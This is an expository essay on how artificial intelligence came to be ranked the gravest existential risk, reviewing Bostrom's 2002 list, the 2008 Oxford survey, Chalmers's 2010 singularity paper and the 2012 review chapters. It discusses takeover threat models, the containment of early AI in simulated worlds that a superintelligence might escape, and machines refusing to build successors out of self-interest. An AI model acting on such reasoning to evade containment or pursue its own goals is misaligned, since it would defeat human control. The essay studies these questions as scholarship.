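# Artificial intelligence as the top existential risk: the publications of 2010 to 2013

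## What is an existential risk, and where did AI stand on the lists before 2010?

An existential risk is a risk of the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or of the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Researchers have studied many such risks, including nuclear war, engineered diseases, asteroid impacts and machines far more intelligent than any human. Many of these researchers now consider artificial intelligence (AI) the gravest risk, and according to a common account, four publications from 2010 to 2013 led to that ranking.

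The philosopher David Chalmers published "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" in 2010. In 2012 the Singularity Institute contributed two review chapters to an academic collection, one by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon and the other by Muehlhauser and Louie Helm. The institute was a research charity founded in 2000 and renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. In November 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn launched the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Because the Centre is an institution, its "publication" here means what its founders wrote and told reporters at the time. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" in 2013. Judging how much these four contributions changed requires knowing where AI stood on lists of existential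 risks before 2010.

### Existential and global catastrophic risks

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorted dangers by scope, meaning how many people they affect, and by intensity, meaning how badly. The theft of a car is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal, so it threatens humanity as a whole and allows no recovery. The collapse of civilization would qualify even if some people survived, provided they could never rebuild it. A Nazi-style regime that lasted a decade would not, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover.

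A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great worldwide harm, which humanity might survive and recover from. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection they edited of essays by specialists on particular hazards, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) deliberately left the lower limit vague. An earthquake that killed 10,000 people would not qualify, but an influenza pandemic that killed 10 million people or cost 10 trillion dollars would. They treat existential risks as an especially severe subset. People can learn from many past global catastrophes, including the Black Death, the 1918 influenza and both world wars, but there has been no existential catastrophe, and humanity could not use the experience of one to prevent another.

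A risk's probability affects how serious it is, but has almost no bearing on whether it is existential. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. People now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom counts it as an existential risk at the time because, given what anyone knew then, there was some chance of it. Calling AI an existential risk is therefore a fairly weak claim, and it does not rank AI above other risks. Ranking it requires comparing it with other risks on a common measure. Bostrom and Cirkovic wanted such comparisons because attention is scarce, and people who study dangers one at a time may focus on the one or two that happen to attract public interest at the time.

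### Good's argument of 1965

AI is on these lists largely because of an argument by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, describes what later writers call a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human. In the central passage, which appears in organism.earth's collection of quotations from Good, he argues that a machine that far surpassed the cleverest person in every intellectual activity could also design better machines than people can, since designing machines is one of those activities. Those machines could then design even better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", in which human intelligence would fall far behind, and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make.

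Good added a condition to that conclusion: the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The danger is that this condition might not hold. The rest of the argument concerns how fast ability would grow once machines design machines, and it doesn't address what the machines would aim at. In 1965 Good seems to have worried more about not having such a machine. The paper, which is the founding text of the subject, opens by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good also thought that somebody would probably build one within the twentieth century, which nobody did.

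That failed forecast did little to discredit the argument. Chalmers began the 2010 paper with the argument, and Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, opened *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) by quoting the same paragraph.

### Fourth of eleven in 2002

Bostrom's 2002 paper contains an actual order. It divides existential disasters into four groups. In a "bang", intelligent life goes extinct fairly suddenly, through accident or malice. In a "crunch", people live on but never develop much further. The other two groups concern a "posthuman" future, meaning a civilization of technologically much-enhanced beings: in a "shriek" it comes about in a narrow and mostly undesirable form, and in a "whimper" it gradually loses everything worth valuing. Bostrom lists eleven bangs:

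1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, for instance microscopic robots that copy themselves and consume the biosphere
2. Nuclear holocaust
3. The shutdown of a computer simulation in which we are living
4. Badly programmed superintelligence
5. A genetically engineered biological agent
6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology
7. Something unforeseen
8. Physics disasters, such as a particle experiment gone wrong
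9. Naturally occurring disease
10. Asteroid or comet impact
11. Runaway global warming

Bostrom writes that he tried to rank the bangs roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction, and later in the paper he says that the rankings in all four groups indicate approximate relative probability. He offers the order as a basis for discussion, not as a firm assertion. He gives no figure for any single hazard, but he thought it would be misguided to put the overall chance of an existential disaster below 25 percent.

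Bostrom's 2002 paper has only one short paragraph on superintelligence. Bostrom writes that the makers of the first superintelligence might mistakenly give it goals that lead it to annihilate humankind, assuming its intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so. In his example, people ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Nanotechnology gets far more space, including an analysis of arms races and, in the policy section, a detailed scenario in which states might have to use force to stop the technology from spreading. Nanotechnology was evidently the danger Bostrom had thought through in most detail at the time.

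Fourth place probably understates AI's share of the catalogue. "Flawed superintelligence" also ranks second among the shrieks, where a badly programmed machine takes over and pursues its faulty goals without ending all intelligent life. The first shriek is a takeover by an "upload", a human mind copied onto a computer, which makes itself ever more intelligent by a process much like Good's. The third is a repressive world government, which in one version comes to power because its members control the first superintelligence. Bostrom thought that shrieks had substantial probability and that crunches were much less likely than bangs. The combined risk from all the scenarios involving machine intelligence might rank above nuclear war, or even above nanotechnology, but Bostrom did not add them up, and the paper lacks the figures needed to do so.

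### The Oxford survey of 2008

Six years later, from 17 to 20 July 2008, the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, held a conference on global catastrophic risks. Most of it had nothing to do with AI. Oxford Martin School's page on the conference lists nuclear terrorism, supernovae, comets and asteroids, pandemics, nanotechnology and ecological disasters among the topics. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the results of an informal questionnaire given to participants. Respondents were asked for their best guess at the chance that, before 2100, each of eight hazards would kill at least a million people, at least a billion people, or everyone. The paper does not give the number of respondents.

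The table shows the median (middle) answer to each question. The last column is the extinction figure divided by the billion-deaths figure.

| Hazard | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction | Extinction ÷ 1 billion dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 13% |
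| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Biggest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 3% |

In the 2008 estimates, AI's rank among the eight hazards rises with the number of deaths considered. It is seventh for the chance of killing a million people. For a billion deaths, war comes first at 30 percent, followed by nanotech weapons, an engineered pandemic and nuclear war at 10 percent each, and AI ties with natural pandemics for fifth at 5 percent. For extinction, AI's estimate is still 5 percent, while those for the other hazards are lower. Nuclear war falls to 1 percent, and natural pandemics fall to one chance in two thousand, almost the bottom of the list. AI therefore already tied with nanotech weapons as the most likely cause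 of extinction two years before Chalmers's paper.

The last column shows why, since the extinction figure for nuclear war is a tenth of the billion-deaths figure, which fits a belief that even a terrible nuclear war would very probably leave survivors. For AI the two figures are equal, as if a superintelligence that killed a billion people would go on to kill the rest. These ratios are only a rough guide, because each median comes from a separate question, and medians do not combine the way one person's probabilities do. But the pattern matches what speakers said at the conference, according to Reason's *The End of Humanity*, a reporter's account of the closing sessions. Presenters acknowledged that neither nuclear war nor nuclear terrorism threatened human extinction, whereas self-improving AI and nanotechnology did.

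Sandberg and Bostrom advise taking the results, including the joint first place, "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, though some of those may have meant zero. Someone who skipped the superintelligence question because they thought it impossible would then have been excluded from the median instead of lowering it. All wars together were only one point behind, at 4 percent, and since the number of respondents is unknown, a few different answers might have changed the order. The estimates are also somewhat inconsistent, because nanotech weapons were given a higher chance of causing extinction than all wars, though one would expect most of the deaths from such weapons to happen in wars. The ranking covers only eight hazards and leaves out asteroids and climate change. Several respondents wrote in climate disasters or a totalitarian world government as risks they thought significant.

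Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) argue in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* that averaging many guesses improves on a single guess only if people judge independently, which is hard to be sure of at a conference. The Oxford participants shared a programme that included a lecture by Yudkowsky on AI as a danger. Beard and colleagues also reviewed several dozen published estimates of existential hazards and found that every source on AI relied at least in part on subjective opinion. Researchers can count craters to help estimate the risk from asteroids, but they had no comparable evidence for superintelligence in 2008, so the Oxford survey is better evidence of what a group of interested academics believed than of how large the danger was.

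AI ranked fourth in Bostrom's 2002 list and first in the 2008 survey, but this doesn't establish a trend, because the two lists cover different risks and the first is one philosopher's opinion. Without the simulation scenario, which the survey did not cover, AI was already third in 2002. The larger change is in nuclear war, which Bostrom ranked second and the survey participants ranked below both AI and engineered disease.

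### What it can mean to come first

Both documents use the probability of extinction, the most natural measure, but a hazard can also rank first by other measures, and writers on the subject switch between them without always saying so.

One factor is how complete the loss would be. A superintelligence scores high here because, as Reason reported Yudkowsky's argument at Oxford, there would be no final battle and nowhere to hide. But it does not obviously score highest. Among the physics disasters in his catalogue, Bostrom describes a collapse of the vacuum that would spread at the speed of light and tear apart all matter in its path. No loss could be more complete, but he ranked physics disasters eighth because he thought them so unlikely.

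Ranking the risks by neglect gives yet another order. A danger may deserve the next hour of work, or the next million dollars, because hardly anyone is working on it, even if it is less likely than others. Bostrom complained in 2002 that scholars had written more about the life-habits of the dung fly than about existential risks as a whole. But he remarked that nuclear war already had a vast literature to which he had nothing to add, so it would rank near the bottom by this measure.

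Urgency is harder to define, since it can mean that a disaster may happen soon or that preparation has to start soon. There was a strong case in 2008 that nuclear war was urgent in the first sense. A speaker at the conference said that the United States and Russia each kept some 2,000 weapons ready to launch in about fifteen minutes. No one knew how to build a superintelligence, so the case for its urgency rested on the second sense. Yudkowsky argued that humanity would get only one chance to build a superintelligence with safe goals, so the research had to be done beforehand.

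Last, a hazard can matter most because of its power over the other risks, and AI stood out in this respect from the beginning. Good's opening sentence implies this, and Bostrom made the argument explicit in 2002 by comparing the orders in which superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology might arrive. If superintelligence comes first, it can speed up work on defences and so shorten the period in which self-copying robots exist without protection against them. If nanotechnology comes first, it does little to make superintelligence safer, except perhaps by making it easier to upload human minds. Bostrom concluded that getting superintelligence early was desirable, since people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway. The same paper ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the likely causes of extinction. That ranking is consistent with wanting superintelligence early,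 but it supports a policy of caution rather than speed.

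## What did Chalmers's 2010 paper argue, and did it compare AI with other dangers?

Chalmers came to the subject through the philosophy of mind rather than the study of catastrophes. In the early 1990s he was a graduate student in the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory, where he began thinking about machines that design better machines, as he recalls in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). In 1997 he found the word "singularity", which he uses as another name for Good's intelligence explosion, on Yudkowsky's website. He returned to the idea in earnest when he was invited to speak at the Singularity Institute's 2009 Singularity Summit, a two-day conference in New York.

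The institute seems to have wanted Chalmers for his work on consciousness. In KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009* (2009), Michael Vassar, the institute's president, promised that the meeting would cover deeper philosophical questions such as mind uploading. According to a reporter for The New Atlantis (2009), an American journal about technology and society, Chalmers told the audience that an intelligence explosion would most plausibly start from simulated evolution. He closed by saying that humans might then live apart from the machines, live as their inferiors, die out, or join them by uploading and enhancing their own minds. He preferred the last, and said that the subject became interesting for him when it reached the questions about uploading.

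He then spoke about the subject on four continents, including at the West Point military academy. In spring 2010 he put a draft online, and the blog post *David Chalmers* (2010) reproduces the announcement, where he calls himself "still an amateur on these topics". Oxford Martin School's *Lecture* (2010) records that the Future of Humanity Institute, which had run the 2008 survey, co-sponsored his Oxford lecture that May. Vassar and Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, commented on the manuscript. The paper therefore had help from two organisations that already took AI seriously as a danger. It can hardly have introduced them to the worry, but it could introduce other people to it.

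Chalmers published *The Singularity* in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010. In it, he complains that Good's article was little appreciated in its day and that most later discussion took place on internet forums, in popular books and at the Singularity Institute's workshops. He lists a few academic exceptions, including Bostrom and Hofstadter. He suspects that the idea's speculative flavour put other academics off, and he thinks this a shame because the argument deserves a proper examination whether or not it succeeds. Uziel Awret, who edited two special issues of the journal about the paper, credits Chalmers in *Introduction* (2012) with the first detailed philosophical analysis of the singularity.

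### The premises and the condition attached to them

Chalmers distinguishes three grades of machine. "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, which is roughly what other writers call human-level AI. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. In slightly simplified wording, Chalmers argues:

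1. Human-level AI will exist within centuries.
2. Within decades of human-level AI, there will be AI+.
3. Within decades of AI+, there will be superintelligence.
4. Therefore superintelligence will exist within centuries, allowing perhaps an extra century for the later steps.

Every line of Chalmers's argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create more intelligent systems. A nuclear war could do this by wrecking the technology, and a government could do it by banning the research. Chalmers keeps the definition narrow on purpose. If a defeater were anything that prevents superintelligence, the conclusion would be only that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it, which nobody could deny. If human intelligence were close to the highest level possible, that would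 not count as a defeater, because the capacity to go further would never have existed. Chalmers therefore has to give some reason to think that human intelligence is not close to the limit.

Chalmers's timescale of "within centuries" was long by the standards of the field. Good had expected his machine by 2000, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Some of these forecasts rested on the growth of computing power, which Chalmers considered a poor guide. He thought the harder problem was finding the right algorithms, which nobody had come close to doing. He wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, or before about 2040, but he put the probability of its arrival before 2100 at over one half.

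Chalmers may have been more cautious in his talk than in print. The philosopher Richard Brown, who heard him speak at the City University of New York, recalled in the comments on his own blog post *The Singularity and Simulation* that Chalmers had spoken of AI within 3,000 years and had thought a forecast of fifty years rather optimistic. This is one listener's memory, and it doesn't contradict the printed figure, since anything that happens by 2100 also happens within 3,000 years. Much later, in WashU's *Q&A*, Chalmers said that language models were turning some science-fiction scenarios into reality. But the 2010 argument doesn't depend on an early date, so someone who expects human-level AI in 2250 can accept all of it.

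### Why expect human-level AI at all?

Chalmers gives two arguments for the opening premise. The emulation argument starts from the claim that the brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. Computers can in principle simulate physical processes to any desired accuracy, and biologists keep learning more about how organs work, so people will eventually be able to emulate a brain. Chalmers defines emulation as simulating the brain's internal processes in enough detail to roughly reproduce its owner's behavior. A system that behaves like an intelligent human would be human-level AI.

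Several well-known philosophers had denied that such an approach could work. J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that human thought goes beyond what any algorithm can do, and Hubert Dreyfus argued that the mind does not follow symbolic rules. Chalmers replies that an artificial system need not be an ordinary computer. If the brain depends on some exotic quantum process, as Penrose believes, engineers could try to build a device that uses the same process. John Searle and Ned Block had objected that an emulation might behave just like a person and still have no mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour. That measure works well enough for assessing danger, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had an inner life.

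Chalmers only partly rejects the objection that if the mind has nonphysical parts that affect the brain, it might be impossible to copy them. He is a milder kind of dualist, who thinks consciousness is something over and above the physical facts, but he sees little evidence for this stronger view.

The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. An opponent can answer that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too long and complicated for anyone to repeat. Chalmers claims only that the argument makes a case that opponents need to answer. He also concedes that each approach to AI had begun with optimistic forecasts and ended in disappointment, and that this should lower confidence. He still thinks the balance distinctly favours AI being possible eventually.

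### From human level to superintelligence

The step from human-level AI to AI+ relies on the idea of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible because, as Chalmers points out, better sex does not produce cleverer babies. Brain emulation has a similar limitation, because making an already accurate emulation more accurate does not make it more intelligent.

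If people reach human-level AI by programming, machine learning or artificial evolution, they should be able to go somewhat further by the same method, because programmers can improve almost any program and can refine a learning algorithm or run it for longer. If they reach it by brain emulation, they could run the emulated brains on faster hardware, modify them, or use them to learn how thinking works, and so find a method that can be extended. An opponent of this step would have to hold that human intelligence happens to be at the limit of what is possible or of what humans can build. Chalmers doesn't find that very plausible, although he has no proof against it.

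For the step to superintelligence, Chalmers turns Good's reasoning into a mathematical induction. AI₁ is the first AI+, AI₀ is its creator, whether human or machine, and δ (delta) is the difference in intelligence between them. He assumes that if one system exceeds another by at least δ, it can create a system that exceeds, by at least δ, anything the other can create. AI₁ exceeds AI₀ by δ, and AI₁ is one of the things AI₀ can create, so AI₁ can create a system, AI₂, that exceeds AI₁ by at least δ. The same reasoning applies to AI₂, and so on, as long as no defeater intervenes.

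The assumption behind this, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He regards it as the argument's most crucial assumption, and whether the argument works depends heavily on how one measures intelligence. Rescaling a measure on which the argument works, for instance by taking logarithms, can make the argument fail. He therefore restricts the thesis to measures that roughly match the ordinary idea of intelligence. To ensure that many small steps add up to a large one, he suggests treating δ as a ratio and superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as a hundred times.

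He also notes that the thesis has to hold only for some type of system that people can build, for one size of step, and for enough steps to reach superintelligence.

### What constant and shrinking gains add up to

How many steps would that take? Chalmers gives the formula: if each generation multiplies ability by δ, a hundredfold increase takes log_δ 100 generations. With a constant gain of 10 percent, δ is 1.1, and

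log 100 ÷ log 1.1 ≈ 48.3,

so the 49th generation is the first to pass a hundred times the starting level. Chalmers suggests that it might be enough for the thesis to hold over about 100 generations, and within that allowance a steady gain of only 4.7 percent would do.

He also describes how the process could fizzle out. Perhaps a 10 percent gain makes the next generation only 5 percent better than the last, that gain leads to one of 2.5 percent, and so on. The total is then the product

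1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × …

which never gets much beyond 1.21, however many factors one adds. The table compares the two cases, with the starting level set at 1.

| Generations | Level if every gain is 10% | Level if the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 |
| 25 | 10.8 | 1.21 |
| 49 | 107 | 1.21 |

Both processes start with a machine 10 percent better than its maker. In one, every later generation also improves by 10 percent. In the other, the gain halves each time, so even an endless series of generations achieves in total only about as much as two generations at the constant rate. Someone who had seen only the first machine, or even the first two, could easily be wrong about which process was under way.

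The explosion could fail in practice even if the gains shrank more slowly than this. Suppose the nth gain is 10 percent divided by n, so the gains are 10 percent, 5 percent, 3.3 percent, 2.5 percent and so on. Their sum has no upper limit, so superintelligence would eventually arrive. But a hundredfold increase would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations, which even at one generation per second is more than a hundred times the age of the universe. For the argument to work within decades, the gains have to stay roughly constant or grow.

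Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious of the structural difficulties, but he expected increasing returns. He argued that a 10 percent increase in the relevant abilities would probably lead to intellectual breakthroughs, and so to an even larger increase next time. As evidence, he compared Alan Turing with an average human. The gap in their design ability seems small on the scale from mice to superintelligence, yet Turing designed a computer and the average human designs nothing of importance. The example suggests that small differences can matter enormously at one point on the scale, but it is much weaker evidence that further differences will matter as much.

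To fit 49 generations into thirty years, each machine would have to produce its successor in a little over seven months. Chalmers justifies these short intervals with a separate assumption, that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than a brain. He connects this with a "speed explosion", an idea the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985. If processor speed doubles with every two years of design work, and machines do the designing, the first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and all the doublings together fit into four years.

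Chalmers says that physics rules out an infinite speed explosion. A speed explosion is logically separate from an intelligence explosion, since a machine could become faster without becoming any better at hard problems. But greater speed could partly offset diminishing returns in intelligence. A machine 21 percent more able than its makers, and thousands of times faster, might still change the world a good deal.

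### The argument without a single measure of intelligence

Many researchers doubt that intelligence is one thing, or that a measure designed for people would mean anything when applied to machines. Chalmers therefore rebuilds the argument around two particular abilities, G and H. G must be self-amplifying, as he suggests programming ability might be: systems with more of it can create systems with proportionately more again. H is an ability people care about, such as a particular kind of reasoning, that increases when G increases enough. If humans can create a system with more G than they have, then, unless a defeater prevents it, G will explode and H will rise too.

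In the formal version, G(x) is the amount of the ability that system x has, and G′(x) is the largest amount that x could give to a system it created. Humans can start the process if our G′ is greater than our G. It continues if, among the systems that follow, G′ grows at least in proportion to G. Each generation then has at least δ times as much G as the one before, where δ is the ratio of the first machine's G to ours.

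H can grow more slowly than G. In an example Chalmers gives, a hundredfold increase in H requires a thousandfold increase in G. If G grows 10 percent per generation, that takes 73 generations, compared with 49 if H grew at the same rate as G.

This version is less well known than the three premises, but it bears more directly on danger. Chalmers writes that people care about an intelligence explosion because particular abilities might explode with it, such as doing science, creating weapons, taking over the world, bringing about world peace and being happy. Few of these abilities amplify themselves, so the rest would explode only if they were linked to something that does. He treats the strength of each link as an open question. A machine could become a superb programmer and remain mediocre at politics or war. He expects enough links to make any explosion an interesting one, partly because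 a system that lacks an ability might still be able to design another system that has it. He does not try to show that the ability to overpower humanity would be among those linked, which would be necessary for ranking AI as a cause of extinction.

### What might prevent it

Chalmers describes three kinds of obstacle to an intelligence explosion. With structural obstacles, no ability amplifies itself in the required way. Machines might soon hit an upper limit, humans might not be clever enough to start the process, or returns might diminish. With correlation obstacles, some ability does explode but brings nothing important with it, as with a brilliant programmer who is good at nothing else. With manifestation obstacles, which Chalmers also calls defeaters, the capacity for an explosion exists but something stops anyone from using it.

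Chalmers considered this last kind the most serious and divided it further. One group, situational defeaters, consists of unfavourable circumstances, such as a disaster or a shortage of energy or money. He could not rule out that a global war or an accident with self-copying nanotechnology would end technological progress before AI arrived. He was less worried about energy, which he expected to suffice for many generations of AI+.

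Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, meaning that someone could continue but chooses not to. As the event draws near, most people may not want to build such machines. Governments may use the law, money or military force to prevent it. The machines may refuse to build successors, either because their designers made them reluctant or because they see that a more intelligent successor would not be in their interest.

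Chalmers considers motivation the main obstacle to an intelligence explosion, but he reports one piece of evidence against this view. He asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the United States might try to prevent human-level AI because of the risks. They agreed that it would not, since holding back would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. Chalmers concludes that an arms race might follow once governments understood the stakes. He also doubts that prevention could succeed indefinitely. If the first AI+ strongly valued creating greater ones, an explosion might be inevitable, whereas an AI+ that arrived later might find other machines already in a position to control it. His view on motivation is therefore a judgement about people and machines he could not observe, and he says the answers are hard to predict.

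If the main obstacles to an intelligence explosion are motivational, the outcome depends partly on what people decide, whereas they could do little about structural obstacles. In the second part of the paper, Chalmers discusses how people could improve the chances of a good outcome.

### Giving machines good values

Most of Chalmers's advice concerns the values the machines should have. He preferred that the first AI+ be based on emulated or enhanced human brains, because such systems would probably keep the basic values of the people they came from. Those values are imperfect but familiar. He doubted that researchers using other methods would wait, though, so someone would have to decide what values a non-human machine should have.

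Human survival and obedience to human commands are obvious candidates for the values to give a machine, followed by things that people value themselves, such as peace, justice and scientific progress. One approach is to make the machine value the fulfilment of human wishes, whatever they are, but it might then fulfil them by changing what people wish for. Another is to make it value the same things that people do, but it might then compete with people for them. Programmers have some control over the result if they write the machine's goals directly. If the machine learns or evolves, they can only reward or select certain behaviour and hope that suitable values develop. Chalmers found evolution particularly worrying because it favours whatever reproduces best, and evolved systems have no particular reason to defer to another species.

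Chalmers gives his clearest account of how AI could end humanity here. A powerful AI+ could do so without aiming to. If it valued scientific progress and were neutral about human existence, Chalmers would not expect humans to survive in the long run. Even if it valued all conscious life equally, humanity's chances would be unclear. Good values could also be lost on the way to superintelligence, for instance if a machine had to build a powerful successor quickly in a crisis and had no time to get the successor's values right.

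Yudkowsky proposed provably friendly AI, a system whose makers could prove that it and all its successors would keep benign values. Chalmers thought it optimistic to expect the first AI+ to be built under such strict conditions, but he accepted the proposal as an ideal. A more modest measure was to give early machines a strong dislike of creating successors, so that people could study each generation before allowing the next. He also recommended external precautions, mainly keeping early systems inside simulated worlds, although he thought this would not hold a superintelligence that wanted to leave.

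How much of this is necessary depends partly on an old philosophical dispute. David Hume held that a perfectly rational being could have any values at all, while Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would also be moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence goes together with rationality, superintelligent machines might be exceptionally moral, and the danger would be much smaller. Chalmers leaned towards Hume's view but was not certain. If Hume was right, high intelligence does not make a machine safe, so its designers have to make sure it has safe values.

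### Did Chalmers compare AI with other dangers?

Chalmers's 2010 paper does not compare AI with other dangers, and the phrase "existential risk" does not occur in it. Near the beginning, Chalmers gives a short list of possible dangers, which are "an end to the human race", an arms race between warring machines, and the power to destroy the planet. Just before it he lists possible benefits, including cures for all known diseases and an end to poverty. He expressly declines to settle whether an intelligence explosion would be good or bad, and he doesn't estimate how likely either outcome would be. Later, when he discusses four places that humans might have in a world with superintelligence, he says only that extinction "speaks for itself". Questions about uploading then take up more than a third of the paper.

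Chalmers argues that an intelligence explosion would be among the most important events in the planet's history, so even a small chance of one is enough reason to think about what form it might take and how to influence it. The argument rests on how much is at stake, counting the benefits as much as the dangers. Any number of other subjects could deserve attention for the same reason, and an advocate of asteroid defence could use this reasoning without disagreeing with Chalmers.

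Other catastrophes appear in the paper as examples of defeaters, which are events that might prevent a singularity. They include nuclear war, which Bostrom had ranked above superintelligence in 2002, and a nanotechnological accident, which he had ranked below it. Chalmers doesn't ask whether these are more or less likely than AI to kill everyone. In his argument, nuclear war and AI are connected, because a war that destroyed advanced technology would also make superintelligence less likely.

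Chalmers's argument did not need a comparison of hazards, and the omission does not look like an oversight, since he was reading authors who had made one. He cites three papers by Bostrom and a technical report by Sandberg and Bostrom on brain emulation, but neither the 2002 list nor the 2008 survey. He also cites Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* for the idea of provably friendly AI.

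A reader can't work out a ranking from Chalmers's numbers. The only relevant one is his probability of over one half for human-level AI before 2100. To get a risk of extinction, the reader would have to multiply it by the chance that such a machine leads to extinction before the century ends, and Chalmers gives no figure for that chance. Everything he wrote is compatible with a chance of just under 10 percent, in which case the result could match the 5 percent of the 2008 survey. It is also compatible with a chance of 1 percent, which would put the result between half a percent and one percent, below the survey's estimate for an engineered pandemic.

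Chalmers came closer to a comparison in his 2012 reply to critics who objected that the environment, nuclear war or dependence on the internet mattered more. He answered that even a 1 percent chance of a singularity within a century would justify having about a hundred people think hard about it, which would leave thousands for the internet and millions for the environment. He did not dispute the critics' ranking. In 2023 he signed the one-sentence statement quoted in Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war.

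## What evidence did the 2012 review papers offer that AI threatens human survival?

Chalmers left open whether superintelligence would be good or bad for humanity. In two chapters published in 2012, the Singularity Institute argued that it would probably be disastrous unless people first learned how to give machines the right goals. Both chapters appeared in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a book from the scientific publisher Springer. Its editors, Eden, Moor and colleagues, thought that the singularity had to become a coherent and falsifiable conjecture before scientists could accept any version of it. They put fifteen questions to economists, computer scientists, philosophers and others, and printed critical commentaries after most of the replies. They gave one of the book's four parts to sceptics, with chapters such as "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen".

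In "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", Muehlhauser and Salamon claim that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and a good chance that superintelligence would follow. They also claim that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits. Salamon and Bostrom had outlined much of the same argument in *The Intelligence Explosion* in January 2011, so the chapter began as joint work between the institute and Oxford. Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter is about why it would be hard to give a machine good goals. Both chapters review other people's findings and arguments and report no new data.

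The economist Robin Hanson wrote the commentary on Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter. The dispute over whether runaway self-improvement would occur is separate from the case for danger, which concerns what a superintelligence would do if one existed.

### Ways of forecasting human-level AI

Muehlhauser and Salamon use "AI" to mean a system that matches or exceeds humans in virtually every domain of interest. IBM's Watson, which had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, was not an AI by this definition. They discuss several ways of forecasting when such a system might arrive and find serious problems with all of them.

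Long-range forecasts by experts have often been little better than those of laypeople. Extrapolating the growth of computing power is also of limited use for predicting when AI will arrive because, as Chalmers had pointed out, the software is the harder problem. Extrapolation works better for brain emulation, because the brain already contains the "software" and much of the remaining work is engineering, such as better microscopes and automated scanning.

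Another method is to ask what share of human abilities machines already have and how fast that share is growing. But nobody knows how to count abilities or whether progress will be steady. Muehlhauser and Salamon compare this to extrapolating from an infant's progress in calculus, which might suggest that the child will learn it around the year 3000, when the child actually learns it in a spurt at 17. Evolution produced intelligence, which might put an upper limit on how hard it is to build, as Chalmers had argued. But we could only ask the question if evolution had succeeded here, so its success doesn't show that success was likely.

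Forecasters can also measure progress by research effort instead of years. A man who digs 100 metres a day will need 100 days to dig a ten-kilometre ditch, but less time if twenty more diggers join him. This correction is sensible, but a forecaster who uses it has to know how much research is needed in total.

### The coin-toss model

The last method uses the field's failure up to that point. AI research is usually dated from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and 56 years later there was still no human-level AI. Muehlhauser and Salamon suggest imagining a weighted coin that someone tosses once a year. AI arrives the first time the coin lands heads. If the chance of heads is p, the probability of 56 years without AI is

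(1 − p)⁵⁶.

If the yearly chance is 10 percent, the probability of the record is 0.9⁵⁶, or about 0.3 percent. If the yearly chance is 1 percent, it is 0.99⁵⁶, or about 57 percent. The record is about 200 times as probable with the 1 percent chance, so someone who had thought the two chances equally likely should now nearly rule out 10 percent.

The same coin can be tossed another 88 times, for the years from 2013 to 2100, which gives the last column of the table.

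| Yearly chance of AI | Probability of 56 years without AI | Probability of AI from 2013 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | 99.99% |
| 1% | 57% | 59% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 99.4% | 0.9% |

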